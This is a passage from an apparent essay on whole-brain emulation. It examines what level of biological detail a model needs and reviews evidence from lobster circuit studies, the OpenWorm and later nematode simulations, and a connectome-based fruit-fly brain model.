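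If errors halve at each step instead, a model that adds a new error of one millionth each time never accumulates more than two millionths. Some brain processes may behave more like this. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies and took part in the 2007 workshop, later told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that he sees a lot of evidence that brains make their own activity more predictable so that different regions can work together. His examples included bursts of spikes and redundant groups of neurons. A lost spike matters less if fifty other neurons carry the same signal.

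For the chaotic processes, Sandberg and Bostrom reply in the roadmap that a model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise. This reply is convincing for numerical precision. Storing a signal with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or about six decibels per bit. Sandberg and Bostrom note that electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts over a background noise of tens of microvolts. A ratio of 100 to 1 is 40 decibels. Seven bits give slightly more than that, and ordinary computer numbers have 32 or 64 bits.

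A model can't simply leave out the brain's noise. The molecules that control some genes and synapses are so few that a single chance collision can decide whether a gene switches on. In some sensory systems, noise helps cells detect faint rhythmic signals, an effect called stochastic resonance. Sandberg and Bostrom think a good random number generator would be an adequate substitute unless the brain's noise contains hidden variables that matter, and they see no evidence that it does.

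A model whose error is smaller than the noise at each step can still leave the noise's range over time, because random noise partly cancels out while a systematic error accumulates. For example, if a synapse's strength drifts at random by about one unit per step, with nothing to pull it back, it will typically have drifted about 100 units after 10,000 steps. A model that also adds a constant error of 0.1 per step will by then have added 1,000 units of error, giving the synapse a strength the original would almost never reach. A model that lacks some slow chemical process could fail in this way, seeming accurate after an hour but not after a month. Tests of a model that is meant to learn would therefore have to run long enough to reveal such errors.

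### A possible history of the same brain

A model that stays within the range does something the original brain could have done, though probably not what it would have done. Is that enough for the model to have the same mind?

We don't require a person's brain to follow one exact course of events. If a few ion channels in a woman's brain had opened at slightly different moments this morning, she might have remembered a different song or answered a letter she ignored. She would still have had a mind, and few people would say that it was someone else's. If we did require an exact course of events, we would have to say that ordinary noise threatens her identity every second.

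The model has to produce the various outcomes about as often as the brain would, and its responses to what it sees and hears must have the right probabilities too. It isn't enough that the brain could have done the same thing. A healthy brain could have a seizure, so a model that had one every hour would meet that standard at each moment. Experimenters can estimate the probabilities of a brain's responses by presenting the same stimulus many times and measuring how much the responses vary. That is practical for a reflex, but nobody can repeat a person's year under the same conditions to see how else it might have gone.

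Whether finer detail can be left out also depends on what "the same mind" means. A brain's possible histories diverge over time, and after twenty years they may include lives with quite different friends and opinions. This is acceptable for success at the level of an individual brain, which requires only that the model resemble the original more than any other brain. It is less clear that each of those lives would be a continuation of the original person. The comparison with noise also can't show that a computer following one of these histories has a mind at all, because they are all histories of a brain made of cells.

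### Single cells and a three-cell circuit

The roadmap's evidence that small events can matter comes from *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (Houweling and Brecht, 2008). Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, then made individual neurons there fire short trains of spikes. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, and on average the single cell's activity induced a response in about 5% of trials. The effects varied greatly from cell to cell and were stronger, though less consistent, for cells that were probably inhibitory.

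This is a problem for models that average over groups of a thousand neurons, because one cell's extra spikes would barely change the average. A model at level 4 or below includes those spikes, so it avoids the problem. The rats had also learned in training to detect very weak stimulation of exactly this area, so the result shows that one neuron can change behaviour under favourable conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

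Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found evidence that some detail can be left out. They studied a rhythm that a small group of neurons produces to move part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Using a three-cell model, they tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 2% of these, or some 450,000 circuits, produced a rhythm that met all the criteria taken from recordings of real animals. Circuits with nearly indistinguishable rhythms often had very different settings. Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms give the same result. A modeller who wanted only the rhythm would not have to measure each setting exactly, although a randomly chosen combination would usually fail.

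Later work from Eve Marder's laboratory shows the limits of this freedom. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, warming the circuit from 7 to 23°C makes the rhythm about four times as fast, but the cells keep firing in the same order and at nearly the same relative times. Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*, heated isolated circuits further. Many lost their rhythm and recovered it when cooled, and above 23°C the relative timing of the cells varied much more from animal to animal.

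The crabs' circuits had nearly the same rhythm (the summary, in the terms of the formal condition) and received the same heat (the input), but ended up in different states. The rhythm is a good enough summary between 7 and 23°C, but not above that. Anyone who claims that a detail can be left out therefore needs to say under what conditions. For a human brain, the equivalent of heating might be a fever, an anaesthetic or a week of poor sleep. A model that matched a person's brain activity on ordinary days could react to any of these in a way that the person's brain would not.

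A third study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021), tests how complex a single neuron's computation is. The researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed compartment model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. Accurate prediction required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors pass current only if a transmitter is present and the voltage at that spot is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on the activity of nearby inputs.

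The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has nothing comparable, since it adds its inputs together wherever they arrive. If real cortical neurons are as complicated as the detailed model, replacing each with a point neuron discards much of what the cell computes. The replacement still may not need to track ion channels, because the artificial network predicts the spikes without tracking them. As with the gaps between channels in the ring, the simplest summary failed but a different one succeeded. However, the target was a simulation at level 5, with no long-term learning, so the study can't be used to judge the importance of anything the target lacked.

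Together, the three studies are evidence against using models of average activity or the simplest point neurons as general-purpose replacements for cortical cells. They leave open whether a cut-off at or below the level of a good single-neuron model would be sufficient.

### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that it is a mistake to look for a level below which detail can be left out. Their December 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *Biological computationalism (why computers won't be conscious)* (2025), proposes that conscious processing depends on a kind of computation that digital machines do not perform. Their own summary, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), lists three features of brain computation. It is *hybrid*, because discrete events such as spikes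 and continuous quantities such as voltages constantly shape one another. It is *scale-inseparable*, because ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain all affect what happens at once, and the algorithm cannot be cleanly separated from its physical implementation. It is also *metabolically grounded*, because a limited energy supply affects what the brain can represent and how it learns.

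In a talk on their paper *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru suggest that keeping scales separate would take too much energy, so evolution reused the same processes at several scales. One of Milinkovic's examples is neurons that never spike. They combine incoming spikes into a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes and uses less energy.

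An argument from energy can also support the opposite conclusion. Rosas and colleagues note that an organism has to control itself without using too much energy, and that controlling something like temperature is far easier than controlling the motion of each molecule. Closed large-scale levels make such control possible, so evolution might favour them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how separate the brain's scales are.

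Milinkovic relies on a measure called dynamical independence, developed by Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth, which measures how far a simplified summary of a system's activity depends on the more detailed activity beneath it. He and his colleagues found a stronger dependence, which he calls scale integration, in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine sometimes left it unchanged or raised it, which could fit a link with consciousness, since people often have vivid experiences under ketamine. Rapid-eye-movement sleep fits less well, because scale integration was lower there than in wakefulness, yet people woken from this stage often report vivid dreams. Milinkovic describes the scales he compares as functional and dynamical, defined by how many variables a summary has. The measurements therefore don't test whether a model could replace individual molecules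 with concentrations, or a neuron's chemistry with a simpler rule.

Milinkovic and Aru's central claim can easily be taken to mean more than the evidence supports. It is well established that the brain's scales interact, and a level 5 model already includes much of that interaction. The further claim that no cut-off is accurate enough would threaten emulation, but they haven't shown this. To establish it, someone would have to show, for every level of detail that is feasible to simulate, that two brain states with the same summary lead to outcomes that differ by more than the brain's noise can explain. Scales can interact strongly even when finer detail can be left out. In turbulence, for example, whirls of different sizes strongly affect one another, but a model can still ignore the molecules.

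*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI for consciousness, describes their position as the view that changing activity at one scale "alters the entire computation". If "computation" covers every physical detail, this is true but doesn't show that a simulation needs all that detail, because it would also be true of a brain whose noise had come out differently. If "computation" means what the brain achieves for the animal, the lobster circuits are a counterexample, at least in models, where large changes to their channels and synapses left the rhythm nearly the same.

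In *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the neurologist Steven Novella agrees that brains are hybrid and that their hardware and software are inseparable, an idea he says goes back at least to the 1970s. But he doubts that energy limits matter for consciousness, since an artificial system might have other limits or none. He also thinks a virtual brain that simulated all aspects of brain function would be conscious, though he asks how anyone could know. His view of a complete simulation doesn't show which aspects a model can omit, so his reply counts only against the claim that simulation is hopeless in principle.

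SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) takes a position closer to the roadmap's, arguing that because analogue systems vary from one run to the next, a digital version need only keep its rounding errors smaller than that variation, as digital music does. A commenter objected that a music file is a fixed recording, whereas a brain is a running process. The objection is fair, because an error in a running process can affect later steps, unlike an error in a recording. The comparison therefore works only for processes in which errors shrink, or in which the simulation need only follow a course the brain could have taken, rather than the one it would actually have taken.

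Milinkovic and Aru also argue that a digital computer only approximates the continuous processes that a brain physically has, and that consciousness may require having them. They don't restrict consciousness to living tissue, and they call their conditions at best necessary for it. If they are right, even a digital model that predicted everything a brain does might have no experiences. Because this objection is to the hardware, making the model more accurate or finding exactly which details can be left out would not answer it.

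### Koene's objection

Koene argues that researchers can't say which level of detail they need until they know what would count as a satisfactory emulation and how to do system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does from measurements of its signals. He told Muehlhauser that the 2008 document was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with how to collect structural data and did not address system identification.

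In system identification, a researcher treats part of the brain as a box, records what goes in and what comes out, and looks for a function that connects the two. She first has to decide which signals count. For an unknown computer chip these would be voltages above and below a threshold, and she could ignore the heat it gives off. Koene's main example is the work of Ted Berger, who built experimental prostheses for the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. Berger's method uses a Volterra expansion, which expresses the output y as a sum of contributions from past inputs u:

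y(t) = k₀ + Σᵢ k₁(i) u(t−i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ k₂(i, j) u(t−i) u(t−j) + …

The numbers k₁ describe the effect of a single input spike i steps ago, and k₂ describe how a pair of spikes changes that effect. Later terms do the same for larger groups. None of them refers to ion channels or chemistry. If the box has one input and its output depends on the last 100 time steps, k₁ has 100 values, k₂ has 5,050 distinct values, and the next term has 171,700. Without good prior knowledge of which terms matter, fitting them soon requires more recordings than it is practical to collect.

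Degeneracy strengthens Koene's point. If hundreds of thousands of parameter settings produce the same rhythm, a researcher can't determine from recordings of the rhythm which setting the animal has. She could fit a very detailed model perfectly to the recordings and still choose a circuit that fails at a different temperature. Extra detail improves a model only if someone can measure the extra quantities or show that their values don't matter.

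Koene seems to accept that a cut-off exists. Asked whether he accepted the assumption of scale separation, he answered "Yes-ish". He suspects that an emulation would use different levels of detail in different places, often modelling the timing of spikes but adding finer detail where local processes require it. He thinks it less likely that anyone will have to map every protein in a brain. On this view, there may be no single correct row in the table of levels, though the table encourages people to look for one.

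Despite his objection, studying levels can be useful before solving the whole identification problem. Beniaguev and colleagues started with a detailed model, removed one component and measured how much simpler the cell's behaviour became. Such experiments can rank the importance of the details in a model, but researchers have to compare the model with living tissue to find out whether it leaves out something essential.

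Koene proposed dividing a piece of tissue into small subsystems, identifying what each one does, and checking whether the reassembled parts behave like the whole. He suggested starting with the retina or a very small animal. He hesitated to recommend the roundworm, despite its tiny nervous system, because its neurons communicate mostly without spikes and each of the 302 does so much on its own that he compared them to 302 separate brain regions. He considered the fruit fly a better guide to how mammalian brains work.

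## What a wiring diagram leaves out: OpenWorm and the roundworm

Biologists have known the wiring of *C. elegans* for longer than that of any other animal. If a connectome were enough to determine what a nervous system does, a working model of this worm should have appeared first, and long ago.

John White and colleagues published the map in 1986. It covers the 302 neurons of the adult hermaphrodite (males have about 80 more). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the project took 15 years because the team traced cells by hand, in coloured pen, on printed electron microscope images. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which link two cells electrically without a transmitter. The images came from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so the map is a composite that doesn't exactly match any one worm. Biologists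 have since mapped around ten individual worms. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age. Worms still behave much alike, so many single connections can't be essential to ordinary behaviour, though the differences may help explain why individuals behave differently.

### From nerve cells to a moving body

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a "new year's resolution" to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, noticed the message, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. By early 2011 the two had assembled a team for what became OpenWorm, an open-source project that depends on volunteers. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) count more than 90 contributors from 16 countries in *OpenWorm*, and report no central source of funding.

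OpenWorm has two main programs. The first, c302, turns a connectome and data about the worm's cells into equations for the voltage of each neuron. The neurons' voltages drive those of the muscle cells, which changes the amount of calcium inside each muscle. The second program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium level into a pulling force. It represents the worm's body and the surrounding fluid or gel as many particles, and calculates how they move when the muscles pull. The modellers can then compare the outline of the bending body with videos of real worms.

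In the 2018 version, signals travelled only from the nerves to the body. If the simulated worm bent or bumped into something, nothing changed in its nervous system. The modellers planned to add signals from the body back to the nerves.

Nobody knew how much detail the neurons needed, so c302 offers several settings.

| Setting | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Every connection acts when the sending cell spikes |
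| B | The same, with an extra variable that follows the cell's firing rate | Gap junctions become electrical links |
| C | One compartment with ion channels | As in B |
| D | Many compartments with ion channels | As in B |

Variants of C and D let chemical synapses transmit continuously, which suits the worm better. But even setting D contains much less information about the worm than one would expect from its equations. In *c302*, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) gave all neurons the same cell parameters. By default, a connection's strength is a fixed baseline multiplied by the number of synapses. A connection counts as inhibitory if the sending cell releases the transmitter GABA, and as excitatory otherwise. The ion channel models are also partly guesses. Sarma and colleagues explain that patch-clamp recordings, which measure current through a cell's membrane with a fine glass electrode,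 exist for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so they had to model the others on related channels in other species.

Gleeson and colleagues tried to use c302 to produce the muscle activity for crawling forwards. They used 39 neurons and gave every connection the same strength, however many synapses it had. They assumed which connections excite and which inhibit, choosing the combination to produce crawling. A steady current kept two command neurons active, while rhythmic pulses drove the first motor neurons in the chain and the muscles of the head. Extra links between neighbouring motor neurons stood in for the worm's sense of its own bending. In a five-second run, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

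The modellers supplied the rhythm, the signs and some of the links themselves, so the result shows only that a chain of cells arranged in this way can pass a wave along. It does not show that the worm's connectome generates crawling.

In 2018, OpenWorm's simulated nerves could move its simulated body, but Sarma and colleagues called the system's level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Their next goal was tap withdrawal, in which a worm crawling forwards backs away from a tap. The model would need a sense of touch and a nervous system able to switch the direction of crawling.

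By 2025 the project had made little further progress on behaviour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm had reproduced basic locomotion but not yet learning or the worm's ability to follow chemical gradients and find a comfortable temperature. An undated OpenWorm roadmap describes the core simulation as working, with 83 issues still to resolve. The project plans to replace the 302 generic neurons with 959 specialised cells of many kinds. White still believes in the goal and has given the project his share of a scientific prize. Larson writes in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the money will pay for newer connectome data in an online worm viewer and for student travel. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* described the re-creation of a small animal's brain function as still in the future, though perhaps only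 several years away.

### Signs, strengths and voltages

OpenWorm had enough computing power but lacked the measurements it needed. Most of the worm's neurons signal with graded voltages, so each affects its neighbours all the time, by an amount that depends on its exact voltage. An error of a few millivolts in a model of a spiking neuron often makes no difference, because the cell stays below its threshold either way. In a graded neuron, the same error changes what every connected cell receives. A model of the worm therefore needs more accurately measured parameters than one might expect for such a small animal.

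The measurements are also hard to make. Patch-clamp recording requires cutting through the worm's tough outer layer and holding the animal still, and it captures only one or a few cells at a time. Most researchers instead use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows more brightly when a cell is active. One large set of recordings covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, but at fewer than two measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no dataset that covers 90% of the worm's neurons at once.

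The connectome can't fill these gaps, because it doesn't reliably indicate whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron C both directly and through neuron B. One unit of activity in A adds one unit to C by the direct path and one unit to B, which passes it on to C with strength w. The total effect on C is

1 + w

If w is 1, C receives two units. If w is −1, the paths cancel and C receives nothing. If w is −2, A inhibits C. All three circuits have the same wiring diagram.

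In a larger network of cells that simply add up their inputs, let W be the matrix of signed connection strengths. The total effects of stimulating each cell are then

W + W² + W³ + …

as long as the sum settles to a finite value. W covers direct connections, W² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The connectome indicates which entries of W are not zero. A wrong sign in one entry can affect every path that runs through it, so the errors don't stay local.

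Even if we know a neuron's transmitter, we may not know whether it excites or inhibits another neuron. The worm's temperature-sensing neuron AFD could inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide (a short chain of amino acids that acts as a signal).

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The most direct way to find out what a connection does is to activate one cell and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell, a calcium indicator, and a set of coloured markers to tell the neurons apart. The worms were awake but immobilised. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for a third or half a second while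 a microscope recorded the others.

The researchers recorded data from 113 animals on 23,433 ordered pairs of a stimulated neuron and a possible responder, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (about 6%) met their strict statistical standard for being "functionally connected". They could confidently call some other pairs unconnected, but for many the data were inconclusive. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a cell that is already active.

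The wiring had some predictive value, since directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than pairs linked only through other cells. But many directly connected pairs showed no functional connection, and the shortest wired path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

A fair comparison has to include indirect paths, so Randi and colleagues also simulated each stimulation in a model built from the connectome, with signs estimated from gene activity. Neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the model predicted the sizes of the responses badly. Its R², the usual measure of fit, was below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average. Fitting the connections' strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing any new connections, improved the match, but it was still poor.

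One reason is that neurons also signal outside synapses. They release neuropeptides and some other transmitters from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these substances can drift to cells with no wired connection to the sender. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and the responses fitted the wiring better.

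The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the connectome model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron called URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and less strongly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but, with high confidence, not in the mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other functionally connected neurons, so neuropeptides don't act only as slow background influences.

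Signals outside synapses explain only part of why the wiring predicts so little, because the fit was still poor in worms that largely lacked these signals. Some of the mismatch may come from the time constants and other parameters assumed in the connectome model. The responses also varied between trials and between animals, probably because they depend on the worm's state and recent history. The worms were not quite normal either, since this strain crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second with the light-sensitive protein switched on, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. But some discrepancies don't depend on the model, such as the responses to RID and the wired pairs with no functional connection.

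For each response, Randi and colleagues calculated a kernel, which describes how the second cell's activity follows that of the first and has the same form as the k₁ term in Berger's Volterra expansion. They then used the kernels to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms of a different strain. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the connectome model did somewhat better, and the kernels did best. The kernels can't show how several inputs combine. Measuring that would require stimulating several neurons at once.

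The kernels represent only relations between the activities of cells, not molecules, yet they capture the fast effects of neuropeptides. The experiment shows that the connectome lacks something important, but it also suggests that researchers may be able to supply some of what is missing at the level of neurons.

### The neuropeptide network

How far this can go depends on how neuropeptides act over longer periods. The worm has more than 300 of them and around 150 candidate receptors. In 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor it activates. Some peptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides.

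Researchers can combine such a list with data on which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. This gives them a second wiring diagram, which shows where peptides could carry signals between neurons even where no wiring joins them. In the version that Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues published in 2023, some neurons are hubs with very many connections. One hub, AVD, also appeared often among the 53 pairs in the stimulation experiment. This overlap is useful independent support for the diagram, because gene activity alone shows only that one cell could affect another, not that enough peptide arrives to do so.

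Some of these peptides act within seconds and others over hours. A model could represent a fast one as an extra connection with its own strength and delay. For one that changes a cell's responses for an hour, the model would need at least a variable for how much of the effect remains, since the same input would have different results before and after the peptide's release. Neither case obviously requires a model that follows individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

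### What later models were tested against

The most complete model since OpenWorm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. Its preprint, *MetaWorm*, describes two linked models, one of the brain and one of the body and its surroundings. The body's movements change what the sensory neurons receive, which in turn changes the movements, a feedback loop that OpenWorm lacked. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated brain has 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and the neurons are divided into compartments less than two micrometres long. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source as a real one does.

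Zhao and colleagues checked five model neurons against patch-clamp recordings and assigned parameters to the others according to their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the typical error was

√0.076 ≈ 0.28

on a scale where correlations run from −1 to 1. This would be a fair result for a prediction, but it is less impressive as the outcome of fitting. As the lobster circuits showed, many different sets of connections can produce similar activity, and the fitting did not strictly require each synapse to match the known transmitter of the cell. In further trials Zhao and colleagues removed the model's synapses, its gap junctions or the branches of its cells, and forward movement suffered. Almost any working network would fail after losing its connections, so a more demanding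 test would silence one cell in the model and the same cell in a living worm.

Another model, modWorm, includes the complete connectome and feedback from the body's posture. According to *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, it crawls forwards or backwards in response to the appropriate nerve stimulation or an outside force. These responses are a better test than crawling alone, because the behaviour has to match its cause.

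Other researchers have tried to predict neural activity directly, without modeling the mechanism behind it. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of artificial neural network on the first half of each calcium recording from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57, and on this trend, predicting roughly two minutes ahead would need recordings from some 8,400 worms. These networks have no body or sensory input, and are simulations in the 2008 sense. They are also an early version of the kind of predictor that Mitelut suggests could share an animal's conscious states if it were accurate enough.

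*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) links neural activity to movement instead. Its model uses a neural recording that was not part of its training data to predict how a worm moves, and can also predict neural activity from the worm's shape. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats each neuron's activity as independent of the others once the behaviour is known. This shortcut is sensible for predicting movement, but it means we can't learn from the model how the neurons affect one another, which an emulation has to reproduce.

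A few modelling studies now attempt the comparison that matters most for emulation, between the effects of intervening on single cells in the model and in the worm. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes "virtual optogenetics", in which the modellers activate one neuron in a model learned from recordings and follow the effect on the rest. They tested the effect of the neuron AVE on AVA, a pair that Randi and colleagues also tested in living worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a whole map of simulated responses with the measured one, for a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Matching such a map is more informative than producing a realistic crawl, because the model has to get many separate effects right and a well-trained body can't compensate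 for a wrong connection.

### Missing measurements or missing levels

The worm shows that a connectome alone doesn't determine what a nervous system does. The map doesn't specify whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how its effect changes over time, and it omits signals that pass between neurons without synapses. Copying a brain from a scan of its wiring alone would require inferring all of this from the scan, which nobody has done even for the worm's 302 neurons.

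But OpenWorm's difficulties don't show that the worm needs a model with molecular detail. A model with one set of parameters for all its neurons, borrowed ion channels and assumed signs for its connections would probably fail even if neurons and their connections were the right level of description. Adding proteins would add more quantities that nobody has measured. BAAIWorm already has much finer compartments than most brain models, and its main weakness is still the unmeasured properties of its cells and synapses.

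To find out whether a neuron-level model is too coarse, researchers would have to build one from good measurements and see whether it still failed. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed roughly this kind of experiment. They would systematically stimulate cells to work out the input-output function of every neuron in the worm, which they expect to take thousands of hours. If a model built from such data predicted the effects of new interventions, including those made after a change in hunger or a period of learning, researchers could leave out the worm's finer chemistry for those purposes. If it failed in ways that better measurements at the same level couldn't fix, that would be evidence that the model needs finer detail.

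## Simplified neurons on a complete map: fruit-fly brain models

The fruit fly is the best available test of level 4, where a model includes single neurons and their spikes but little of what happens inside them. Biologists have an almost complete map of its brain and can switch particular types of cell on or off in living flies, so they can check a model's predictions cell by cell.

The map, which Eon also used, comes from FlyWire, a collaboration that reconstructed the brain of one adult female from electron microscope images. Software has also predicted which transmitter each synapse releases from how the synapse looks in the images. Gap junctions are missing, because nobody can identify them in these images, and the map stops at the neck, so it lacks the nerve cord that moves the legs. (It also had left and right the wrong way round for a while, until researchers noticed that the images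 were mirror-reversed.)

### From synapse counts to spikes

The brain model in Eon's fly began as an academic project. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave each of the 127,400 proofread neurons in their version of the map the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. Every neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps by

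w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The input then fades over about 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds more slowly, over about 20 milliseconds. By these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron fires after a single incoming spike only if the sending neuron has at least about 160 synapses on it. Otherwise it needs several spikes close together.

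The sign of each connection depends on the sending neuron's predicted transmitter. Acetylcholine counts as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate count as inhibitory. About 7% of the neurons release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act as neuromodulators. The model treats these three as ordinary excitatory transmitters, which Shiu and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit.

The researchers took every other setting from earlier work and chose only the 0.275 themselves. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a fly extends to eat. The model therefore starts with a roughly calibrated response to sugar, but nobody trained it to do anything else.

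In the model, the researchers make some sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate and see which other cells respond. They can also silence a cell or activate it directly, then use light-sensitive proteins to do the same in a living fly.

Some of the predictions were surprising. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed MN9, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to slightly salty food. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis towards weak sugar water. The flies still responded to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons blocked this response in both the model and the flies.

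Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model also predicted that only the first group would strongly excite this cell, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed it. A reader of the map would probably have expected both groups to do so. In the model, three inhibitory cells counteract the second group, although Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

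### What the 91% measured

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments and found that 91% agreed. A typical prediction was yes-or-no, such as whether activating a certain cell makes the fly extend its proboscis. They tested this for 106 cell types in a single screening experiment.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
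| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect in flies, so predicting no effect for every type would have been 87% accurate. The model's positive predictions were more impressive, since ten of the eleven were correct, though it missed four of the 14 types that had an effect. Shiu and colleagues recognised the problem and also reported the accuracy without the screen, which was 84%, or about 49 of the other 58 predictions.

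These other predictions mostly concern feeding and grooming circuits that biologists had already studied closely. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can each trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight of them can activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar, but the model predicted a clear loss of that response for only three of those five.

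None of these figures measures how well the model predicts the amount of activity. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate, and they count a cell as active if it fires at all. The worm's connectome model failed at a harder task, which was predicting the size of each response. So we can't conclude from the 91% that wiring predicts more in flies than in worms.

Shiu and colleagues suggested reasons for some of the model's errors. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because it quiets a second inhibitory cell that was holding the response back. This can't happen in the model because its neurons are silent until stimulated, so the second cell has no activity to quiet. Giving the neurons some background activity might fix this without going below level 4.

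Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies, but the model predicted it would be neither necessary nor sufficient. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silent. Usnea therefore probably relies on a signal that a map of synapses doesn't show, a gap the worm experiments also revealed.

The model's yes-or-no predictions depend much more on whether each connection excites or inhibits than on its exact strength. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, with some adjustment of the input, left at least 85% of the predictions correct. Changing the strength of inhibition by half in either direction left at least 88% correct. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and when Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory in the model, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.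 The false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

The researchers also tested whether the wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection weights. Sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. This is good evidence that the model's success depends on the fly's wiring. But the test somewhat favors the real network, because the researchers had chosen the value 0.275 to make that network respond strongly to this same input. A stricter control would shuffle the connections but keep each neuron's number of partners.

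Even when the sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons (about 0.4%) respond. The model includes nearly the whole brain, but a feeding experiment tests only a few hundred of its cells while the rest do nothing.

### Training the unmeasured properties

Another approach is to fix the wiring and let a computer search for the properties nobody has measured. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for 64 cell types in the circuits that detect visual motion. Its model combines detailed maps of small areas and repeats the pattern across the visual field, which gives 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The model neurons have graded voltages, since many cells in this part of the fly's brain don't spike.

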